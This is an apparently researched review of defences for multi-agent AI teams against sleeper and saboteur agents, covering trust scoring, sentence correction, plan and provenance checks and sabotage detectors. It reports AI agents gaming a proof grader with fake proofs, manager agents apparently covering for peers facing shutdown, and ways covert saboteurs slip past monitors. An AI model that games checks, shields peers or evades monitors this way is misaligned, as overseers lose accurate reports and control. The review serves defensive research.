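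In runs without an attacker, a language model gave the teams' plans an average quality rating of 3.56 out of 5 without a guardian and 3.67 with one, over 500 runs per team. Nöther and colleagues found no significant difference. An average like this can hide some false alarms. If a guardian wrongly stopped 2% of runs and each stopped run scored 1 out of 5, the average would fall by only 0.05, even though the users affected would get no plan at all.

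Stopping the run also suits an attacker that wants to prevent the work, since it only has to behave suspiciously.

### Trust that falls faster than it rises

A single odd message may be an honest mistake, so a team that expels an agent after one alarm will lose many honest members. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) therefore judges agents by their record. It is designed to defend against sleeper agents, which work honestly until some condition triggers a harmful act.

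Every instruction between agents first goes to a small, fast model. If this model is confident that the instruction is harmless, the instruction goes through. Otherwise a jury of teammates with relevant expertise and sufficient trust votes on it. Each juror also states how confident it is, and the system calculates

risk = sum of (trust × confidence) for jurors who vote "harmful" / sum of (trust × confidence) for all jurors.

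Suppose one juror has a trust of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9, so its vote has a weight of 0.81, and two others have weights of 0.40 each. If only the first votes "harmful", the risk is 0.81 / 1.61, or about 0.5. One trusted and confident juror counts about as much as the other two together. This helps when the juror is honest, but a sleeper agent that has built up trust gets the same influence.

The verdict then changes the sender's trust. DynaTrust keeps a running total α of evidence that the agent is safe and a total β of evidence that it is not:

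- after a safe message, α rises by ω;
- after an unsafe message, β rises by ω × Ψ;
- trust = α / (α + β).

The factor ω is at least 1 and is larger for critical tasks. The penalty Ψ is much larger than 1, so one violation outweighs many good messages. If trust falls below 0.3, the system cuts the agent off and starts a copy with the same role but none of the old agent's memory.

With invented values of ω = 1 and Ψ = 10, an agent with α = 20 and β = 1 has a trust of 0.95. One violation raises β to 11 and lowers trust to 0.65. The agent then needs 200 safe messages to return to 0.95. Trust falls below 0.3 only after five violations in a row. An agent with a longer honest record, say α = 100, could commit 23 violations in a row and still stay on the team. The rule is therefore harsh on occasional offenders, but it lets a sleeper agent commit more violations before removal if it first builds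 up a long safe record.

In a published example of 100 turns with 20 attacks, trust in the agent dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered in between. The system didn't replace the agent until turn 69. The jury can block individual messages before an agent is replaced, so the earlier attacks may not all have succeeded.

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust in four agent frameworks with five models each, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The tests included five ordinary programming tasks for every attack. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of framework and model. The count of blocked attacks excludes those that the model refused by itself, so refusals do not inflate the result.

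| Version | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast screen only | 7% | 1% |
| Jury only | 41% | 15% |
| DynaTrust without the trust record | 80% | 7% |
| Full DynaTrust | 92% | 2% |
| Isolation after a single alarm | 95% | 15% |

Isolating an agent after a single alarm blocked slightly more attacks than DynaTrust, but the team then completed 66.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84.9% with DynaTrust and 85.4% without a defence. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction without a record, blocked 48.7% of attacks.

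The trust record improved both columns of the table, which suggests that it does more than make the system stricter. The jump from 41% to 80% is harder to explain, because a jury that judges every instruction already sees everything the fast screen would pass to it. The attacks drew on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the results may apply more to agents that turn openly hostile than to agents that quietly falsify a figure.

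Even with a false-alarm rate as low as 2.2%, only about 4% of alarms would be correct if one task in a thousand were an attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that voting adds delay and cost, which they don't quantify, and that colluding agents could dominate a jury.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

Cutting off an agent also discards whatever useful information it provides. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, May 2026) introduces STAR, a system that instead corrects the false parts of a message and keeps the rest.

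After each round of discussion, a language model checks all the sentences in an agent's message in one call. It labels each sentence true or false, states its confidence from 0 to 1, and corrects any sentence it labels false. The agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidences for the sentences labelled false. If the score exceeds a threshold, teammates receive the corrected message with an explanation of the error, and the agent's vote no longer counts towards the final answer.

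In one published example, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer was "concert", but the malicious agent argued for "building". The checker accepted two supporting sentences with confidence of 0.95 and 0.90. It flagged the false conclusion with confidence of only 0.40, so the whole message had a suspicion score of 0.40. Luo and colleagues explain that language models tend to be overconfident when they confirm truths and hesitant when they identify falsehoods.

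Because the score is a sum, it also depends on how much an agent writes. Five slightly doubtful sentences at 0.3 each add up to 1.5, while one decisive lie at 0.40 adds only 0.40. A threshold may therefore flag a long-winded honest agent and miss a malicious one that writes little.

The tests used teams of five agents, two of them malicious. Each team discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds and then voted. The questions came from three sets, 400 from each, covering general knowledge, common sense and logic. The malicious agents acted either independently or together. When they cooperated, each read the other's latest answer and decided whether to back it or add a new argument.

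Cooperation lowered task success from 35.67% to 30.33%, a drop of 5.34 percentage points, or about 15% in relative terms. The drop is wrongly described in the abstract as a relative drop of 5.34%. The 36.76% average improvement that Luo and colleagues report for STAR is also in percentage points.

The table shows task success averaged over the three question sets and three models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-3.5 Turbo). Running cost is the number of tokens, the units of text a model processes, relative to an undefended team. ARGUS is another defence that reviews and corrects messages. BlindGuard and G-Safeguard analyse communication patterns between agents to find and isolate suspicious agents.

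| Defence | Independent attackers | Cooperating attackers | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 30.3% | 1.00 |
| Challengers and inspector | 47.7% | 43.3% | 1.40 |
| ARGUS | 49.3% | 47.7% | 7.66 |
| BlindGuard | 55.9% | 48.2% | – |
| G-Safeguard | 56.5% | 59.3% | – |
| STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% | 2.03 |

With STAR in place, attackers gained almost nothing by cooperating. Most of STAR's benefit came from its corrections. When Luo and colleagues turned off the corrections and only excluded suspects from the vote, average success fell to 47% against independent attackers and 42% against cooperating ones. With corrections but no exclusions, it was 65% and 63%, respectively.

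Luo and colleagues' tests also show that an old result can carry over poorly. Challengers and an inspector, which had recovered nearly all of the lost performance in the best case in 2024, gained 19 to 42 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With GPT-5-Nano, they gained only 1.75 to 6.75 points, although attacks had left that model's teams plenty of room to improve. The tasks and the number of attackers also differed, so the newer model is not the only possible reason for the smaller gains.

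STAR identified more than 70% of the malicious agents with every model and question set. Luo and colleagues call this detection accuracy, but it is a detection rate, so it doesn't count honest agents that the checker wrongly suspects. High task success suggests that such mistakes did not ruin the teams' work under attack, but it doesn't show how STAR would affect a team with no attacker.

### Can an inspector see an error that its author hid?

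Huang and colleagues compared syntax errors with semantic errors, where the code runs but does the wrong thing. Before they added any inspectors, semantic errors did more damage on average across six systems. Correct and incorrect code can look almost identical, and telling them apart requires understanding the task. A comment saying that faulty code was correct was enough to mislead all six systems.

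Three systems performed better when the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, because their agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. An attacker may therefore do more harm with a few subtle errors than with many obvious ones.

Stronger models were also better at hiding errors. With GPT-3.5, agents told to make hidden errors lowered performance by 11.4%, compared with 12.1% for errors inserted by software. With GPT-4o, the drops were 18.2% and 11.3%. A stronger model might help an inspector catch more of these errors, but it also makes the attacker more effective.

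Even so, the inspector in the three-agent programming team recovered most of the loss, probably because the problems were short enough for it to solve by itself. STAR's checker had no outside evidence, but many of its questions concerned common knowledge. In both cases, part of the improvement may come from adding another honest agent that knows the answer.

STAR helped less where the checker was less likely to know the answer. On the logic questions with GPT-5-Nano, teams using STAR succeeded in 45% of cases against independent attackers and 41% against cooperating ones, compared with 47% and 52% for teams using G-Safeguard, which doesn't correct facts. Because STAR checks sentences separately, it may also miss a faulty argument whose individual steps all look true. Luo and colleagues plan to give the checker external knowledge.

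Guardians had a similar difficulty in the debating team of BAD-ACTS, where attackers argued for wrong answers instead of requesting forbidden actions. The guardians reduced attack success there by only 10% to 33%, depending on the model.

For the shop's tax report, an inspector that knows the tax rate can correct the 7% by reading the message. If only the researcher has seen the till records, the inspector would need access to them to correct yesterday's sales total, even if it used a stronger model.

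An inspector may also notice a fault and choose not to report it. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research suggesting that manager agents may misjudge their peers' work if a poor review could lead to a peer being shut down.

### Agents that audited their peers unasked

In the experiments above, the builder appointed the inspectors, but in Google DeepMind's experiment with 100 mathematical agents, some agents started auditing on their own. Forum user skybrian quotes the September 2026 paper at length in a post named after it, *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*.

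The agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They could message each other, post on a public board and read a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would earn zero credit. Only the automatic grader enforced these instructions, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

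The agents honestly solved 37 problems in just under an hour. Then one agent found that a flaw in the grader let it replace a hard statement with a trivial one. Its fake proofs entered the library, where other agents learned the method. Within 27 minutes, all 34 remaining problems had fake proofs.

The agents ended up in four groups:

- 9 exploited the flaw.
- 5 at first held back but later joined in.
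- 24 refused and opposed the cheating.
- 62 never noticed it.

The agents that opposed the cheating did what a system's builder would want from an inspector. One examined the library after a peer could not understand some of the proofs, found that they were fake and explained this to three teammates. Another reproduced the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, posted a warning and filed a bug report before quitting. Others staged a boycott, demanded that the cheaters lose credit or proposed checking that proofs matched the original statement.

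Their audit exposed the fraud and the method behind it but did not save any of the 34 problems. The complaints went to a channel that nobody monitored during the run. tbreak reports that the agents also could not remove fake proofs from the library or penalise the cheaters. The paper calls this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

Speed was another obstacle. Most of the 62 unaware agents were still working on difficult proofs when the problems ran out, and a warning on a public board cannot help agents that don't read it in time. The rules also rewarded speed, because the first accepted submission locked a problem and left less work for the honest agents.

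The opposition also did not stop other agents from cheating. Agents that had held back saw cheaters go unpunished, and one concluded that the threat of zero credit "now appears to be a bluff". The visible library gave the auditors evidence, but it also gave some of their peers a reason to cheat. The same division appeared in independent runs, so it was not unique to this one.

The Indian Express reports that the researchers recommend monitored communication channels, penalties that increase with repeated offences, and rules that agents make collectively. These measures could have helped here, since the agents that opposed the cheating outnumbered the cheaters by 24 to 14. But a malicious agent with the power to delete proofs could use it against honest work, and no agent had that power in the reported runs.

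Unlike an inspector that only reads messages, the auditors had access to the complete proof files in the library, so an agent that doubted a proof could study the code and run it. The grader had accepted each fake proof, but an agent that compared the file with the original problem could see that the proof was for a different statement.

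## Checking plans and claims against the goal and the evidence

The kind of comparison that exposed the fake proofs also works for plans and claims. Agents can compare a plan with the user's request or with a plan another agent wrote separately, and they can ask what evidence supports a teammate's claim. These checks don't depend on the teammate's honesty, but they require something reliable to compare with, and honest work can also fail them.

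### Does the plan still serve the goal?

*PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested two ways of checking plans in teams with a planner, an executor that carried out the plan and a critic that judged the result. All three agents in a team ran on the same model, and the attacker could only add text to what the planner read. The tests covered nine models and four kinds of task: financial reports, medical information, coding and travel planning.

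In the goal check, the same language model that wrote the plan scores from 0 to 1 how well each step serves the user's original request. The check flags the plan if the average score is below 0.4.

Averaging can hide a single harmful step. Suppose four of the five steps in the shop's plan score 0.9 and one, sending the customer list to an outsider, scores 0. The average is 0.72, so the plan passes. A check on the lowest score would catch that step, but it would also flag more necessary steps that look odd.

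### Would another planner have planned it this way?

For the other check, a planner built on a model from a different family receives the same goal but none of the attacker's text. A program then counts how many steps it would have to add, remove or replace to turn one plan into the other:

divergence = steps changed / steps in the longer plan.

If the divergence exceeds 0.4, the check flags the plan.

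The table averages the published detection rates over eight of the nine models. It leaves out DeepSeek-R1, whose results need separate treatment.

| What the attack changed | Goal check | Second planner |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | 63% | 79% |
| The priority of steps | 78% | 89% |
| The facts behind the plan | 27% | 87% |
| The planner's role | 39% | 82% |

The goal check did worst when the attacker supplied false facts, because a plan based on false facts can still serve the goal. For example, a plan that uses a tax rate of 7% still aims to produce the shop's monthly report. Results also varied widely between models. According to Wang's text, the goal check caught every substituted goal on Qwen-Plus and GPT-5, but the rates in the detailed results are 82% and 92%. On Llama-3.3-70B it caught only 18%.

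The attack did not change DeepSeek-R1's plans. The goal check correctly flagged none of them, but the second planner wrongly flagged them all.

Wang did not report how often either check flagged clean plans, but other figures in the paper suggest that the second planner would do so often. Even without an attack, the average divergence between plans for the same task was 0.45 for GPT-5 on coding and 0.54 for o1 on financial reports, both above the threshold. Plans from two different models would probably differ more. If the check also flags most clean plans, detection rates of 80% to 90% are weak evidence that it can distinguish attacked plans from clean ones.

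The experiment also does not show that the checks prevented much harm. On Qwen-Plus, at least one of the two checks flagged between 78% and 100% of attacked plans, depending on the attack, but turning both on lowered the attack success rate only from 69% to 62%. That rate counted plans that the critic judged to have drifted or become unsafe, so a flag from another check may not have affected it.

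### Why planners on the same model share blind spots

Planners that run on the same model tend to make the same errors, as do voting agents that share a model. If one planner overlooks the requirement to leave customers' names out of a sales report, the other probably will too. If one accepts a forged company policy as real, a copy that reads the same policy is likely to accept it as well.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B showed this pattern in Wang's tests. Their critics approved at least 95% of the attacked plans for every type of attack. Wang then had other models score how well the plans matched the goal. Clean plans scored 1.00, while the approved attacked plans scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama. When Wang asked GPT-4o to criticise its own plans, it flagged at most 10% of the attacked ones.

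However, a shared model is only part of the explanation. Llama-3.3-70B flagged 30% to 100% of its own attacked plans when asked to criticise them, although Wang writes that it caught none. Llama was also one of the two scoring models, and its scores agreed closely with those of DeepSeek-V3.1. The same model apparently detected problems in one role that it missed in another.

The second planner's input may matter as much as its model. Wang's second planner had both a different model and a clean view of the task, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In *PlanGuard*, Gong and Deng (2026) tested a clean view alone. Their second planner ran on the same model as the agent it checked, DeepSeek-V3.2, but saw only the user's request and the list of available tools.

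PlanGuard's planner lists the tool calls that the request should need, and a program compares each call the agent tries to make with this list:

- If the tool and its settings match, the call goes through.
- If the tool is not on the list, the program blocks the call.
- If the tool matches but the settings differ, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless.

In tests with 1,054 attack cases, PlanGuard lowered the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0%. The starting rate was high partly because Gong and Deng had told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output. The 0% rate also follows from the design, since hostile text in a tool's output never reaches the planner, and a call to a tool outside the planner's list cannot go through. The experiment used a single agent, but it shows that a second planner on the same model can be useful if it doesn't read the attacker's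 text. Using a different model is still worthwhile as a guard against mistakes that happen without an attacker, such as forgetting to leave out the names.

### When a plan differs for a good reason

Suppose the second planner expects the shop's team to look up the tax rate, read the sales records, design the report, write the program and test it. The team's own planner discovers that last year's program still works, so it plans to look up the tax rate, find the old program, update the rate and test the result. Turning the first plan into the second takes two replacements and one deletion, so the divergence is 3/5, or 0.6. Wang's check therefore flags the team's plan, even though it is a sensible shortcut.

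Suppose a deceived planner keeps all five expected steps and adds one that sends the customer list to an outsider. The divergence is 1/6, or about 0.17, so the plan passes the check. Counting changed steps measures how unusual a plan is, which is a poor guide to whether it is harmful.

When PlanGuard allowed only exact matches, it blocked harmless work in 27% of cases in one part of the test and 38% in the other. Many of these false alarms came from trivial differences, such as two ways of writing the same date. When a model reviewed differences in the settings, the false-alarm rates fell to 1.0% and 3.3%.

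PlanGuard still blocks any tool that the second planner did not expect. If finding last year's program requires a file search that isn't on the list, the team can't use the shortcut. This rule causes the most trouble when the next step depends on what the agent reads, as when a user asks it to handle whatever the accountant has requested by email. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) describes a more flexible checker, which can accept a skipped step if the agent already had the information.

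*AgentTracer* (2026) measured how often a check of individual steps against the user's intention raised false alarms. In 100 runs without an attack, the check flagged 38 of 394 steps. A manual review found that 25 of these departed from what the user wanted and 13 were false alarms. The false alarms affected only 3.5% of the legitimate steps, but could have disrupted up to 13 of the 100 runs. A goal check can also be useful without an attacker, because agents drift from the task on their own, as they did in the 25 correctly flagged steps.

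### How a refused request returns as a teammate's report

A plan can fit the goal and still rest on a false report from a teammate. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, studied such reports in simulated teams of robots controlled by language models. (A different Huang team tested challengers and inspectors.) The robots patrolled warehouses, worked in a hospital, escorted hazardous cargo and matched items with carriers. In some tests an outside attacker could talk to one robot, and in others the attacker controlled a robot.

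Suppose an outsider tells a patrol robot to send its teammate into a restricted aisle. The robot can refuse because the request breaks a rule. But if the outsider convinces the robot that the aisle has been cleared for entry, the robot may pass this on as a routine status report. The teammate finds nothing to refuse in a report from another member of its team, so it enters the aisle. The rule was sound, but the teammate treated it as no longer applying because of the false report.

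Huang and colleagues compared three ways of organising communication. In the direct design, robots message each other. In the mixed design, a central planner proposes an initial plan and the robots then work out the details among themselves. In the central design, robots report to the planner, which revises the plan and assigns the work.

The table gives results for robots with safety rules in their prompts. "Claim adopted" means the first robot passed on the outsider's claim and at least one teammate accepted it or acted on it. The other columns give the average share of each task's possible unsafe actions that took place, calculated from the published results.

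| Design | Outsider's claim adopted | Unsafe actions, outside attacker | Unsafe actions, attacker controls a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 93% | 62% | 83% |
| Mixed | 46% | 56% | 38% |
| Central | 30% | 16% | 26% |

The central design did best, probably because the planner had to accept a claim before it could change another robot's work. The mixed and central designs can be compared fairly because both faced the same two tasks. The direct design had three different tasks, so its worse results may be partly due to those tasks rather than to how the robots communicated. The two attacker columns are also not fully comparable, because only the outsider's column counts unsafe actions by the robot the attacker used.

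### What safety prompts achieved

Safety rules in the prompt made individual robots much better at recognising unsafe requests. Their average safety score rose from 65.52 to 91.35 out of 100, while their scores for ordinary abilities hardly changed. Across all team designs, the rules also reduced the share of unsafe actions from 62% to 47% when the attacker was an outsider, and from 79% to 54% when the attacker controlled a robot.

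A robot's high score when tested alone did not mean that its team was safe. In the warehouse patrol, Qwen3 scored 98.3 with the safety rules, but its team performed an average of 5.6 of the six possible unsafe actions when an outsider attacked. Individual testing also missed a benefit of the rules. GPT-4o scored 100 with or without them, but its team performed all six unsafe actions without them and 1.6 with them.

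An earlier version of the study, *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026), found that such failures are hard to detect from each robot's local behaviour alone.

### One claim through the provenance gate

Huang and colleagues built a gate that checks where a claim comes from and what supports it before a teammate uses it. For example, if robot 1 heard from an outsider that the north aisle is clear and reported this to robot 2, the gate would check the report's source and support before robot 2 used it.

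1. **Interception.** The gate receives the report before robot 2 does. In the central design, it would sit between the robots and the planner.
2. **Classification.** It identifies the report as a claim that an area is clear. Other kinds of claim include finished work and approved handovers.
3. **Search for evidence.** It looks for an inspection result or a verified record from the planner. Robot 1 has not inspected the aisle, and the planner has no record of a clearance.
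4. **Label.** It labels the claim as verified, unverified, contradicted or in need of a local check. This one is unverified. If an inspection had found the aisle blocked, the claim would be contradicted.
5. **Delivery.** Verified claims go through unchanged. The gate adds a warning to all others, so robot 2 reads that the report is not conclusive evidence that the aisle is clear.

Robot 2 still has to decide what to do. It could inspect the aisle itself or wait for the planner, but nothing prevents it from ignoring the warning and going in.

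The gate's test used only Qwen3, with one task for each design and three runs in each setting. The table shows how often the robots committed a violation and how many different unsafe actions the three runs produced in total.

| Design and attacker | Violation rate without gate | Violation rate with gate | Unsafe actions without and with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, outsider | 93.3% | 44.4% | 16 → 8 |
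| Direct, controls a robot | 100.0% | 55.6% | 15 → 10 |
| Mixed, outsider | 87.5% | 37.5% | 21 → 9 |
| Mixed, controls a robot | 66.7% | 54.2% | 16 → 13 |
| Central, outsider | 33.3% | 11.1% | 6 → 2 |
| Central, controls a robot | 38.9% | 16.7% | 7 → 3 |

The average violation rate over the six settings fell from 70.0% to 36.6%. The rate fell in every setting, though the drop in the mixed design with an attacker-controlled robot was small enough to be due to chance.

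Of the 45 unsafe actions that remained, 26 happened when the attacker controlled a robot, and 40 happened in the two designs where robots message each other. Huang and colleagues do not explain each case. Most likely, robots acted despite a warning, since the gate only adds labels. Some harmful claims may also have received no warning. The gate judged 610 messages and verified 92, but the published counts don't show whether any of the 92 led to an unsafe action.

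Robots sometimes repeated the false claims more often with the gate than without it. In the direct design with an attacker-controlled robot, repetition rose from 0% to 38.9% while violations fell from 100% to 55.6%, so a test that counted only how far a claim spread would have made the gate look harmful. Huang and colleagues suggest that the robots were mentioning the claims while marking them as unverified.

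The study did not measure the gate's effect on honest work. In the central design, the gate attached a warning to all 103 messages it judged. If many honest reports carry the same warning, robots may waste time checking them or learn to ignore the warning. Blocking every unverified claim would probably prevent more violations but would make this problem worse.

### A true claim without evidence

Suppose the shop's researcher correctly reports a tax rate of 17% but gives no source. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) would hold the figure back, because it treats every new claim as untrusted until the system has confirmed it or found outside evidence. The checker in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* would let the figure through, because it may not treat an untraceable value as a sign of attack. It can reject a value only by quoting the hostile instruction that demanded it, so it would also let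 through a false 7% that came with no instruction.

Agents' unsupported claims deserve some suspicion even when nobody is attacking. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) rechecked ten claims by agents to have fixed faults in code, and four failed. Because the sample was so small, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a message protocol that classes each claim as proven, unproven or failed, so the recipient doesn't have to either believe or reject it. A separate service records what agents do in a log that they cannot alter, and an agent attaches the relevant records to its message. If an agent says that a manager approved a refund, the recipient can check the record of the approval. A claim that rests only on the agent's own word is always unproven, while one that is malformed or contradicted by the records has failed.

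The coder can then treat the researcher's 17% as unconfirmed and look up the rate before using it. But the label has to stay with the claim, or the next agent may treat the figure as settled. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents changed the meaning of claims and added unsupported details when they passed them on as plain text. In a five-stage chain, agents kept the meaning better and added fewer such details when they passed on each claim with its source, evidence and history. The method does not check whether the claims are true.

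### A false claim with plausible evidence

Suppose the researcher reports 7% and cites an official tax table that was correct until last month. The source is genuine and lists 7%, so a gate that only checks whether evidence exists would probably verify the claim.

Ghosh's results show the same weakness. In a test with 926 messages, 712 of which contained a lie, the protocol rejected 626 of the lies and marked 76 as unproven. It accepted the other 10, all of which relied on outdated records. In these cases, the sender cited a program's earlier test pass, although somebody had since changed the program and the tests had then failed. An ordinary agent protocol with no such evidence accepted all 712 lies. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, so attacks by other researchers might find more gaps.

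The 1.4% acceptance rate also depends on recipients not acting on unproven claims. If recipients treated such claims as true, 86 of the 712 lies, or 12%, would get through.

The protocol proves that an event happened, but the recipient often needs to know more. A record can show that the researcher downloaded a tax table, but not that the table is right or still in force. The recipient also has to trust the service that keeps the log. For claims that can go out of date, the safest check is to repeat the observation just before acting on it. The reviewer can rerun the tests on the current version of the program, and the coder can look up the tax rate for the month the report covers.

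## Covert and mixed strategies

Repeating an observation just before acting on it can expose a false report, however honest the report looks, but repeating everything would double the team's work. Most checks therefore run only when something looks wrong. A covert act does not look wrong, because it resembles an honest mistake or an ordinary judgement. A stricter check will flag honest members who make similar mistakes and judgements. If this reasoning holds, no setting of the check can distinguish a careful saboteur from an honest colleague.

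According to *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), most defences for agent teams assume that an attack is explicit in what the agents write. This criticism applies much more strongly to some kinds of check than to others.

### Signs outside the wording

Every check needs some sign to react to, and that sign can be something other than the wording of a message. Agents that collude to fake a consensus leave a pattern in who supports whom. An altered plan may differ in structure from one that a second planner wrote, and a false report can contradict a record of what happened.

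*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) compared a check on wording with a check on records. The attacks planted notes in an agent's memory that falsely recorded a safety step as already completed. A filter looked for suspicious wording, but an attacker that adapted to it succeeded as often as with no defence. The attacker's notes were plain sentences like those real agents write, so the filter could not reject them without also rejecting genuine notes.

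The other defence checked whether the step had taken place. It let through none of the adaptive attacks in 300 trials per model, though the attacks' true success rate could be as high as 1.3%. Only a true note has a matching record, even though a false one can read exactly the same. These tests involved single agents, but the same reasoning applies to a teammate's report.

Records are less useful for checking judgements. If the shop's coder chooses a slow and complicated design, the log will show the choice but not whether the coder made it in good faith.

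### When a saboteur sounds like an honest dissenter

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, measured how closely malicious messages resembled honest ones. Like SecMAS, the detectors they studied turn each message's meaning into a list of numbers, but these detectors use the lists to look for unusual messages. The distance between two lists shows how much the messages differ in meaning.

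In an open attack, malicious messages were on average 0.236 away from honest ones. Honest messages that favoured different answers were 0.198 apart, so the attacker stood out even when honest agents disagreed. In the best disguised of three covert attacks, malicious messages were 0.156 away from honest ones, while honest messages that disagreed were 0.162 apart. A threshold strict enough to flag that attacker would also flag many honest agents for disagreeing.

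Zhang and colleagues also prove that such detectors must accept some malicious messages. Suppose a detector accepts any message with a score of at least 0, every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. The detector then accepts every message whose distance from an honest one is at most

γ / L.

A detector with γ = 0.3 and L = 2 accepts everything within 0.15 of an honest message. Training on obvious attacks may produce a large γ, because the detector can separate those attacks from honest messages without drawing a tight boundary around the honest ones. A tighter boundary would leave the saboteur less room, but the detector would probably also reject more honest messages that differ from its training data.

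The table shows the percentage of general-knowledge questions that teams answered correctly. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN are detectors of the kind just described. The confidence check blocks or discounts messages written with low confidence, as measured by the probabilities the model assigned to its own words as it wrote them.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Confidence check |
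|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Open | 21.4 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
| Covert: gradual shift | 36.6 | 43.4 | 32.6 | 62.8 |
| Covert: disguised push | 39.6 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 48.6 |
| Covert: sown disagreement | 40.2 | 44.2 | 35.0 | 46.8 |

G-Safeguard raised accuracy by 21 points against the open attack. Against the three covert attacks, it raised accuracy by 7 and 4 points in two cases and lowered it by 9 in the other. GUARDIAN raised accuracy by 13 points against the open attack but lowered it against all three covert attacks, probably because it removed honest messages. These results are good evidence for the common claim that defences stop open attacks and miss covert ones.

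The confidence check's results weaken that claim. It gained 26 points against the gradual shift, nearly restoring normal accuracy, but only 9 and 7 points against the other two covert attacks. One check can therefore miss an attack that another detects.

The confidence check works best early. In the first round, confidence separated covert attackers from honest agents with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 probably means chance. If the team let every message through, the score fell to 0.55 by the third round because honest agents started repeating the attacker's claims. Blocking suspicious messages from the start kept it at 0.75. Limiting which agents could talk to each other also slowed the spread of the attacker's claims. By the last round, attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when all agents heard each other, compared with 18% when they formed a chain.

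### Four kinds of hidden sabotage

Zhang and colleagues' attackers all pushed the team towards a wrong answer. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, covered a wider range of sabotage. They placed one saboteur at random in a team running on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. The saboteur played its normal role, wrote fluently and never openly refused to help.

Each team had one of three structures. In the central structure, a coordinator assigned the work and a validator checked the result. In the layered structure, an analyst split the task, specialists solved the parts, and a validator combined and checked them. In the peer structure, agents discussed the task as equals and voted.

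Each team received 100 questions from each of six sets, covering general knowledge, mathematics, biographies and programming. The table shows the average accuracy loss across the six sets, in percentage points, calculated from the published results. The examples are from the shop.

| Sabotage | What it might look like | Central | Layered | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior solution | Arguing for a needlessly complicated program because it is "safer" | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
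| Shifted question | Steering the team from the sales report to a forecast nobody requested | 7.2 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| Invented fact | Presenting a tax rule that does not exist as common knowledge | 9.3 | 12.2 | 18.8 |
| Delay | Raising so many minor concerns that the job takes longer | −0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Performance fell most when peer teams worked on programming problems. They solved 84% of the problems without a saboteur, 55% when one invented facts and 51% when one shifted the question. Xie and colleagues suggest that peer teams suffered more because nobody checked a false claim before it spread. They also warn that centrally coordinated teams may lose their advantage if the coordinator is the saboteur.

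Delay hardly affected accuracy but increased token use by about 25% in central teams, 49% in layered teams and 56% in peer teams. A test that scored only the final answers would have missed this attack, even though the user pays for the extra tokens.

The sabotage was no less damaging in larger peer teams. When the saboteur shifted the question in programming tasks, accuracy was 56% with three agents and 31% with six. Some of this difference may be due to the difficulty of coordinating six agents rather than to the saboteur.

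### Looking for changes in conduct

Xie and colleagues also built a detector, AgentXposed, which looks for changes in an agent's apparent personality. It uses HEXACO, a model of human personality with six traits, one of which covers honesty and humility.

1. A language model gives each agent a score from 1 to 10 on each trait, based on its role description and early messages.
2. As the team works, the detector updates the scores and measures how far each has moved from its starting value. If the average change is greater than 1, it starts questioning.
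3. The detector asks indirect questions that depend on the agent's earlier answers, an approach borrowed from a police interrogation method called the Reid technique. It updates the scores again and identifies suspects by how much they have changed.

Averaging can again hide a clear warning. If an agent's honesty score falls from 8 to 5 and its other five scores stay the same, the average change is only 0.5, which is too small to trigger questioning. A saboteur that is hostile from its first message may also show little change, because its starting scores already reflect the sabotage.

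The detector still found most saboteurs. The table gives the detection rate for each team structure and, in the last column, the range of precision.

| Sabotage | Layered | Central | Peer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferior solution | 78% | 75% | 74% | 81–84% |
| Shifted question | 70% | 69% | 66% | 77–79% |
| Invented fact | 68% | 66% | 68% | 77–79% |
| Delay | 64% | 60% | 56% | 75–78% |

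Xie and colleagues also tested two undisguised attacks, in which an agent either stated fabricated facts with confidence or displayed an openly malevolent personality. In central teams, the detector's F1 score (the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision) was above 89 on both undisguised attacks and between 67 and 78 on the hidden ones.

The detector's results came only from multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, which may have made it easier to notice an agent that kept favouring worse answers. In open-ended work, where several solutions may be acceptable, the same behaviour could look like a reasonable preference.

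Precision would also be much lower in a company where saboteurs are rare. The published percentages for inferior solutions in layered teams fit a test with 80 saboteurs, in which the detector found 62 and wrongly flagged 12 honest agents. If each team had one saboteur and three honest agents, the detector wrongly flagged 12 of 240 honest agents, or 5%. At that rate, if only one team in 100 contained a saboteur, the detector would flag about 20 honest agents for every saboteur present, and only about 4% of the flagged agents would be saboteurs.

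### Removing a suspect or guiding it back

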